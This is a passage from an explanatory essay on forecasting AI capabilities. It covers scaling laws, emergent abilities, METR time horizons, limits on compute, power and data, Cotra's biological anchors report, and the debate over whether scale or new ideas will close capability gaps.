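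A long delay is strong evidence that a technology is impossible only if there was good reason to expect it early. In a hypothetical case, people have sought a technology for 75 years, and the probability that it was impossible was 10% at the outset. Under the plain rule, a possible technology would have only a 1 in 76 chance of failing for that long, so the probability that it is impossible rises to 89%. Allowing for impossibility then lowers the chance of success in the next ten years from 12% to about 1%. With Davidson's first-year chance of 1 in 300, a possible technology would have an 80% chance of failing for 75 years. The probability that it is impossible then rises only to 12%, and allowing for it lowers the ten-year chance from 2.6% to 2.3%.

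## When a trend in scale supports a prediction

The waiting rule ignores progress, which AI developers measure constantly. Predictions that a capability will come with scale usually rest on those measurements. Forecasters reason that developers will have a certain amount of computing power by a certain year, that this will cut a model's prediction error to a certain level, and that a model with that little error will have the capability. Researchers know a good deal about how error falls with scale, but much less about which abilities appear at which level of error. Nobody can be sure how long the supply of chips, text, electricity and money will keep growing.

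### From scale to error

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a fragment of text). Its error on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. If p is 50%, the error is 0.69, and if p is 1%, the error is 4.6. The model's loss is its average error over a large amount of text.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as scale grows. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

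L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that even an infinitely large model with unlimited text would have, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents a and b set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

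Two years later, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered the data points from a published chart and found that the original formula did not match them well, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would also have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

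| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion adjustable numbers (N), on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). The next table shows the results of both formulas for those values and for a version with ten times as many of each. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the larger version needs 100 times as much.

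| Fit | Floor | Error from model size | Error from limited text | Loss | Loss with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Corrected, 2024 | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

With either formula, each hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the remaining error above the floor, so each increase helps less than the one before. The correction also lowers the estimate of how much further scale can reduce error. Chinchilla was 0.25 above the floor in the 2022 version and 0.16 above it in the corrected version, which leaves over a third less room for improvement.

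OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a formula to the results of models that had used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. But such a formula applies only to one training method and one kind of text. A better algorithm changes the formula's constants, and the formula can't predict when someone will find a better algorithm.

### From error to ability

Loss is an average over all the text, and any single skill makes up a tiny part of it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. On simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters. A forecaster who plotted only the smaller versions' scores would have seen a flat line.

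Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of measure. For example, a model doing addition might have the same chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right, but receive credit only if all ten are correct.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
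|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy on each digit raises its score from about 0% to 11%. Improving from 80% to 99% then raises the score to 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the reported jumps in one large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. When they gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

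Forecasters can look for partial credit before deciding that a flat score means no progress. But partial credit may not be enough for users, since someone who needs a ten-digit sum needs every digit to be right. Some jumps also remain when scoring is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models stayed at chance under such scoring until their loss fell below a threshold.

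*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, got worse, moved erratically or showed no trend. Small changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the pattern. The models were small by current standards, and scores near chance are noisy, so the share of predictable tasks might be higher for the largest systems. Even so, a forecaster who knows that loss will fall can't assume that the score on a particular task will improve.

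Average scores over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, because the irregularities partly cancel out. Some single scores are predictable too. OpenAI predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But on another task, larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the decline.

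### A benchmark score worked through

Suppose a benchmark score rises from 5% to 10% when developers use ten times the compute, and someone predicts that the score will reach 90% with more scale. The amount of compute needed depends on the shape of the curve. Reaching 90% would take 16 more tenfold increases if each adds five percentage points, but just over three if each doubles the score, although continued doubling would soon push the score above 100%, which is impossible.

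The log-odds scale avoids that problem. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, which rises slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

A tenfold increase in compute raised the score from 5% to 10%, and so raised the odds from 0.053 to 0.111. This multiplied the odds by 2.11, which added 0.747 to the log-odds. At 90% the odds are 9, which is 81 times the odds at 10%. Since ln(81) is 4.39, raising the score to 90% at the same rate would take 4.39/0.747, or about 5.9, more tenfold increases.

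| Further tenfold increases | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 6 | 91% |

If compute grows tenfold a year, the score reaches 90% in about six years. If it grows threefold a year, each tenfold increase takes about 2.1 years, and the score reaches 90% in about twelve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute for leading models grows 3.6-fold a year and that better algorithms make it 3.0 times as efficient each year. Together, these raise effective compute more than tenfold a year. The six-year forecast therefore assumes that better algorithms help on this benchmark as much as they do elsewhere, while the twelve-year forecast roughly assumes that they don't help at all.

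The starting scores are also uncertain. Even if the benchmark has 1,000 questions, chance variation in which ones the models got right could put the number of further tenfold increases anywhere from about four to eleven. With 100 questions, the two scores would be too close to establish a trend.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Six tenfold increases make a millionfold increase. If the training run that scored 10% cost $100 million, and only spending changed, the run that scored 90% would cost $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. Most of the increase would have to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

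A shortage of chips has already held developers back once. Each major GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, explains why GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Continuing the trend would have required at least 200,000 advanced chips, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of the year and needed many of them to serve customers. Reasoning training had also become a cheaper way to improve a model. Josh You of Epoch AI calculated that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he called unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require about fivefold annual growth, which he thought might be feasible.

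Money also limits scaling. In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect about $500 billion in combined capital spending that year, much of it on data centres and chips. If that spending tripled every year for three more years, it would reach $13.5 trillion, more than 40% of US annual output. The companies could double their spending again, but they can't keep tripling it every year for long.

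Electricity takes longer to arrange than money. Developers expected to finish the first one-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company in 2026, each using about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs would need between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. To get from one gigawatt in 2026 to 16 in 2030, developers would have to double their power supply every year.

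Text may run short even if the other inputs to training keep growing. In the worked case above, a hundredfold increase in compute came with a tenfold increase in text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, so ten times as much would be 360 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (2024) estimates the total stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, though with a wide range. Developers can reuse text a few times with little loss of value or train on text written by other models, and reasoning training depends more on problems with checkable answers than on new text. These methods ease the limit, but they also move training away from the conditions under which researchers fitted the formula.

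Better algorithms can make up for scarce chips. The startup Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model trained with its method matched a leading Chinese open-weight base model using about one-fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. A fiftyfold gain equals about three years of growth in physical compute at the rate Epoch AI estimates, but companies can't buy another such gain the way they can buy more chips.

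Budgets also limit test-time compute. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 of AI agents' work a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A year of growth at that monthly rate would bring spending to more than $600,000 a day for each researcher. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an AI agent delivers more improvement per dollar than people do. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people need about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Newer models may do better, but more money alone would not have closed the gap between these models and people.

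### Time horizons

Many forecasters now extend a trend in ability directly instead of a trend in loss, most often using METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against task length, meaning the time people take. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

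Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR enlarged its set of tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimate, 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

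A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach 167 hours in nine or ten months. With the old doubling time of seven months, they would take about a year and a half. METR's first extrapolation of the seven-month trend gave a date of 2030.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are very uncertain. In a January post by one of the measure's creators, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimated growth rate is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the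 human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

An error of that size, a factor of 2.3, is 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it moves a predicted date by only about four months. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect on longer forecasts. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the doubling time would look longer than it is.

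### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Researchers outside the leading companies had little recent data on loss until November 2026, when OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the loss of 13 models on text from the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. These figures aren't comparable with Chinchilla's, because code is easier to predict than ordinary writing.

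In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws did not predict this acceleration, because they imply that if compute grows at a steady rate, loss falls by less each year as it nears its floor.

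The formula could still hold if effective compute had jumped. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the steep fall is catching up, and the rate should drop again. The measurement may also be flawed. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. He doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, but the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that it may be.

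Nobody knows the error floor for OpenAI's code, and the compute needed to reduce the error depends heavily on it. Suppose, as with Chinchilla, that 100 times the effective compute halves the error above the floor. Reducing the error from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 20 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 4,000 times if it is 0.7.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. He also writes that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and that nobody could have predicted that the mathematical results would come at 0.76. The record therefore supports predicting that models will improve, but not that they will gain a particular skill.

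Ability can also rise while loss barely changes. thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from reasoning training, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on that training. The opposite happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but two broader indexes of ability stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which loss would miss because it measures one token at a time.

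### The biological anchors forecast

In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when AI would match people. She started with the computing power needed to train such a system. Nobody knew the figure, so she took several guesses from biology, ranging from the computation a human brain performs while growing up to that performed by all of evolution, and weighted them by plausibility. She then estimated how quickly developers would gain effective compute, based on their spending, the price of computing and the progress of algorithms. Her forecast centred on the early 2050s.

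On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reviews how the parts of Cotra's forecast have held up. Cotra was right that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs, when many people doubted it. She was close on spending and on the price of computing. She made a smaller error by leaving out the growing length of training runs. Her serious mistake was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, which Epoch AI later put at 200%.

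Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on a study of image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet by a factor of 44, halving it about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for human-level AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but nobody could yet measure progress towards human-level AI. Her caution was reasonable but moved the estimate the wrong way. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious gains, than on hard ones.

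The effect on the date is large because the error compounds. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200% a year. Suppose that human-level AI needed ten billion times the effective compute available in 2020, and that physical compute doubled every year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Date when effective compute is sufficient |
|---|---|
| 30% (Cotra's assumption) | 2044 |
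| 68% (the AlexNet rate) | 2039 |
| 200% (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2033 |

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Anyone checking a forecast like this can start by changing each input in turn to see which one moves the date most, and then ask how much work went into that input.

Calling the forecast decades late assumes that current forecasts are right, because human-level AI has not arrived. Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's date with present estimates, which mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Researchers can check the growth rates against data, but they can't check the biological guesses until someone builds the system, and those guesses could still be wrong by a large factor.

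### Signs that a trend should not be extended

A trend becomes unreliable when the measure nears its ceiling. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its older set of tasks, which contains too few long ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66, so an apparent acceleration around that time could have been noise. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had made progress look slightly too fast by inflating recent models' horizons more than older ones'. Most benchmarks reach their ceiling sooner. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that test questions from widely used ones have leaked into training data.

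A forecaster should also be wary of a trend whose cause is in dispute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one, and Epoch AI finds that its highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that this speed-up was OpenAI's alone, and that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace only in late 2025. On this reading, reasoning training gave each company a single boost at a different time. METR explains Anthropic's boost differently. Its best guess, which Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research. The pace should now hold steady if nostalgebraist is right, but it could keep rising if METR is right, because each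 model would help to build the next. METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, but Anthropic redacted much of it, so outsiders can't settle the question.

Sometimes the predicted date depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. The January METR post discusses a model in which each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. There is little data on how much easier, and changing that number moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. A forecast based on such a model should give the whole range of dates.

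The most common problem is that the trend was measured on tasks that differ from the predicted ability. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and one model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. Even if visual computer use improved as quickly as software, it would lag 19 to 24 months behind. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that reasoning training has not focused on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff in METR's November tests found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

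Even within software, ordinary work is harder for AI than the benchmark tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate that AI completes 80% of real tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extending the benchmark trend gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap exists because employees know their own systems and finish the same task faster than METR's contractors, so it counts as shorter. Employees may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. The share of two- to four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still rose from 23% in March to 46%. But their success rate ranged from 79% on monitoring training runs to 25% on writing the code that runs finished models, so a forecast about one of those jobs needs its own trend.

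Forecasters can also give up on a trend too early. In late 2024, the press declared scaling dead, and GPT-4.5's disappointing release a few months later seemed to confirm it. Epoch AI's researchers attributed the slowdown in pretraining to a shortage of chips and the cheaper gains from reasoning training, and expected pretraining to grow again once companies had built more data centres. In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than at any time since 2022.

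## How to tell a shortage of scale from a missing idea

A rising trend shows that models are improving, but not whether they will reach a particular ability. To judge that, a forecaster has to ask why models lack it. If the cause is too little scale, developers can close the gap with money and chips, and the trends give some idea of when. If an idea is missing, the date depends on when someone thinks of it, which trends in computing power can't predict.

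### The case for scale

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known argument for scale, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to treat available computing power as fixed, so they improve a system by building in what people know about the task. This helps at first. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

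One of Sutton's examples is a speech recognition contest that the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. They lost to statistical methods that used less built-in knowledge and more computation. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision. He chose the cases himself, and the methods that relied on computation won in all of them, so these cases can't show how often the lesson fails.

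After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that intelligence may need nothing more than simple artificial neurons and learning algorithms, applied to varied data at a large enough scale. The main evidence was that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its input. Nobody had designed it to do this, and GPT-2, with less than a hundredth as many parameters, mostly couldn't.

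Gwern also suggested why larger networks might learn general skills instead of just memorising more facts. A network can get sums right by storing the answers or by learning how to add. Storing them is easier at first, but there are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and 81 million pairs of four-digit ones. Once the training text contains enough different sums, a procedure for adding takes less room than the stored answers, and training favours it. Researchers still debate whether this explanation is right.

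Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026 (*Dario Amodei*) that he still held the view he had set out in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei thinks seven things matter, and that clever designs are not among them: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and range, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at larger scale, and two technical conditions to do with normalisation.

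As of late 2026, Dwarkesh Patel agrees that current models lack important abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he writes that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". But he expects AI systems to become good at AI research and then find the remaining ideas quickly. He thinks deep learning has needed little new theory in the past 15 years, and that much of its progress came from persistence and from combining known ideas.

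Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Its central component, attention, lets a model draw directly on any earlier part of a text. Many researchers already knew about attention, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If other useful combinations of known ideas remain untried, thousands of AI agents might find them soon.

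### The case for a missing idea

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, made the most sweeping case for a missing idea in his essay "Creative Blocks" (shortened version, Oxford Martin School, 2012). Deutsch is sure that machines can be intelligent, because the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object, including a brain. But he thought the field had made "no progress whatever" in sixty years. He argued that nobody could specify what a program should do because nobody understood how people create new explanations, which he called a problem for philosophy rather than computer science.

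Deutsch found it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough". He reasoned that people can create explanations and apes can't, so the necessary information must lie in the small differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* pointed out a gap in this argument. Suppose intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three of them. The difference in DNA would then describe only the fourth, and anyone who discovered it would still have to build the other three.

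François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, separated skill from intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its practice. With enough practice data, developers can train a system to almost any level of skill at a known task, so a high score doesn't show intelligence. Chollet designed a set of abstraction puzzles to test for intelligence.

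Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks text contains too little information for AI to learn from. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. A common objection is that children born blind also learn to reason and talk.

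Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks work well on cases close to their training examples and badly on cases far from them. He wants to combine networks with explicit rules and symbols. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, reports Marcus's view that language models would never deliver the general-purpose digital workers that companies had promised for that year. In one example, an OpenAI agent spent 14 minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. Newport adds that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, "implicitly agreed" with Marcus. But Karpathy had predicted a "Decade of the Agent", which means he expected such agents to arrive late, while Marcus expected that language models would never produce them.

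Sutton also became a critic of language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he objected that they learn what people say rather than what happens in the world. He argued that they have no goal, so nothing makes one answer better than another, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that models trained on olympiad problems do have the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of physical actions by trying them. As Patel summarized the strongest version of this view, language models can't learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture however much they are scaled up.

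Sutton's view of language models is consistent with his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which supporters of these models often cite. He accepts that the models use massive computation, but they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, just as search overtook programs built on human chess expertise.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped to start the era of scaling at OpenAI, thinks it has ended. In November 2025 he told Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Researchers now had to look for ideas again, but with much bigger computers. He doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He was most troubled that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming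 for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student does nearly as well after 100 hours, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing.

These critics disagree about what is missing. Sutskever is struck by how little data a teenager needs, and if he is right, researchers need to find a better way for models to learn. LeCun thinks a small child has already had far more data than any language model, which would make the kind of data much of the problem. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat their views as support for the same missing idea.

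### What counts as scale

Hardly anyone on either side thinks that scale alone or new ideas alone will be enough. Someone had to invent search and learning, the methods Sutton favours. Even the strong form of the scaling hypothesis applies only once someone has found an architecture that scales, and Gwern called GPT-3's design obsolete and expected better ones. Patel expects new ideas, and Sutskever expects further gains from scale. The two sides mostly disagree about whether ideas found along the way count as scale and how hard the remaining ones will be to find.

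Reasoning training is the clearest example. Zvi's summary of Amodei's list includes "an objective function that scales", so Amodei can treat reasoning training as more of what he predicted in 2017. Sutskever regards it as a switch to a different recipe. He thinks the word "scaling" becomes ambiguous once developers find a new way to train, and asks, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?" Patel raised a related difficulty with Amodei, which was that pretraining had well-known public scaling laws but nobody had published one for reinforcement learning by early 2026.

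Better data is just as hard to classify. Patel helped run a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than model design did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating synthetic text.

| Development | Why someone might call it scale | Why someone might call it an idea |
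|---|---|---|
| The transformer | It let developers use far more computing power | Larger versions of older designs would have used that power less well |
| Better training data | Developers put it through the same kind of model | Someone had to invent the filters and the synthetic text |
| Reasoning training | It can absorb enormous amounts of computing power | It was not part of pretraining at any size |
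| Models that run code | They can do more computation on each question | Marcus counts this as the use of symbols he had asked for |

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, published a survey with 475 respondents, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. This is good evidence that most academic researchers doubt scaling alone will be enough, but it isn't a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. Someone who expected the missing ideas within two years and someone who expected them in fifty could both have answered "very unlikely". The survey also doesn't show whether scale will be enough for a narrower ability, such as folding laundry or proving theorems.

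A more recent assessment comes from AI100, a Stanford-based project whose international panel reviews the field every five years. According to Smith's (2026) summary of the latest report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. But it thinks scaling is running into limits on data and computing power, so the frontier is shifting to reasoning and test-time compute. Amodei could accept nearly all of that and still call the shift to reasoning part of scaling.

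A forecaster can avoid the argument by writing down, on the day of the forecast, what "the present approach" includes. Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that language models would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with more scale. Models reached that standard in 2025, after being trained to reason. The forecast was right if it allowed new training methods. If it meant more pretraining alone, nobody knows, because no company trained a large enough model that way to find out.

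### Missing methods and missing theories

A missing idea may be a method or a theory, and which one it is greatly affects how soon the capability could arrive. Researchers looking for a method know roughly what they want and can tell when they have it, so they may find it by trial and error. For example, researchers who want a better way to train a robot's hand can count how often the hand drops things. If a theory is missing, nobody knows what to try. Deutsch thinks AI lacks a theory, because nobody can describe the process that creates explanations well enough to test a program for it.

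So far, deep learning has mostly needed methods rather than theory. Drawing on experience training models, Beren (2026) writes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that practitioners often know what works without a good theory of why. Coding agents make it easier to try things, so Lambert expects good ideas to become much more valuable than the skill of turning them into software.

The same problem can look like a shortage of scale or a missing idea, as the LessWrong discussion of Deutsch's essay shows. One commenter argued that "creativity is just search". A program could generate random hypotheses about dark matter and test each one against the data, so only engineering remained. Another replied that this was correct but unhelpful, like saying that dark matter is just physics. A third compared it to defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. The size of the search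 space supports the critics. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10¹⁴⁸ statements of 100 characters, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Random search is therefore hopeless without some way to pick out the statements worth testing.

Language models now provide such a guide in mathematics by proposing plausible steps instead of random ones. Engineers built that guide without first solving Deutsch's philosophical problem, which supports the commenter who expected engineering to be enough. But Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Inventing a fruitful field lacks the test of success that comes with proving a stated conjecture.

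Patel's optimism about AI research depends on the missing ideas being methods rather than measures. He offers several tests of general ability, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a system trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. AI agents can try thousands of designs against a given test. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that turning a vague concept into a measure that can't be gamed is most of the work. Patel's reply is fair for pretraining, where the loss on unseen text is already a good measure, but weaker for an ability such as good judgement.

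Ideas may also be getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude from an economic model that this is probably true of AI research. Each unit of progress has taken more resources than the one before. But AI may also be speeding up the search. Patel cites a figure from Anthropic that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI makes the search ten times faster but the next idea is ten times harder to find, finding it will take just as long.

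### Five questions to ask about a gap

The following questions combine these arguments into checks a forecaster can make. Nobody has measured how often they lead to the right answer, and a forecaster shouldn't add up the yeses to get a score.

| Question | What a yes suggests | What a no suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does performance rise steadily with scale, at a cost someone can pay? | More scale may be enough | Scale is too expensive, or something else is missing |
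| 2. Does the gain survive new variants and repeated tries? | The system has learned something general | It has learned the test, or it is unreliable |
| 3. Does a proof or known mechanism limit this design at any size? | Developers must change the design or how they use it | Scale might work, but this alone is weak evidence that it will |
| 4. Can anyone name the missing part and show it working in a small system? | A method is missing, and engineers may find it soon | Either nothing is missing, or a theory is |
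| 5. Does spending compute differently move the result? | Developers may already have enough computing power | The obstacle may lie deeper than the way they use it |

### 1. Does performance rise steadily with scale, at a cost someone can pay?

More scale can supply a missing capability only if performance improves with scale and improves fast enough to reach the required level with compute someone could buy. Suppose AI systems fail at 40% of attempts at each of two tasks, and users need that cut to 5%. On the first task, ten times the compute halves the failure rate, so three tenfold increases would reach the goal. On the second, ten times the compute cuts the failure rate by only a tenth, from 40% to 36%. Performance on the second task still improves steadily, but reaching 5% would take almost 20 tenfold increases, which no one could ever buy. Only the first task meets both conditions.

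The answer can change as budgets do. Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million. At the same prices, a model trained with 100 times the compute would cost about $500 million. Many researchers in 2020 thought such spending absurd, but companies have since spent far more on AI. Forecasters should therefore consider how much someone might spend as well as past spending.

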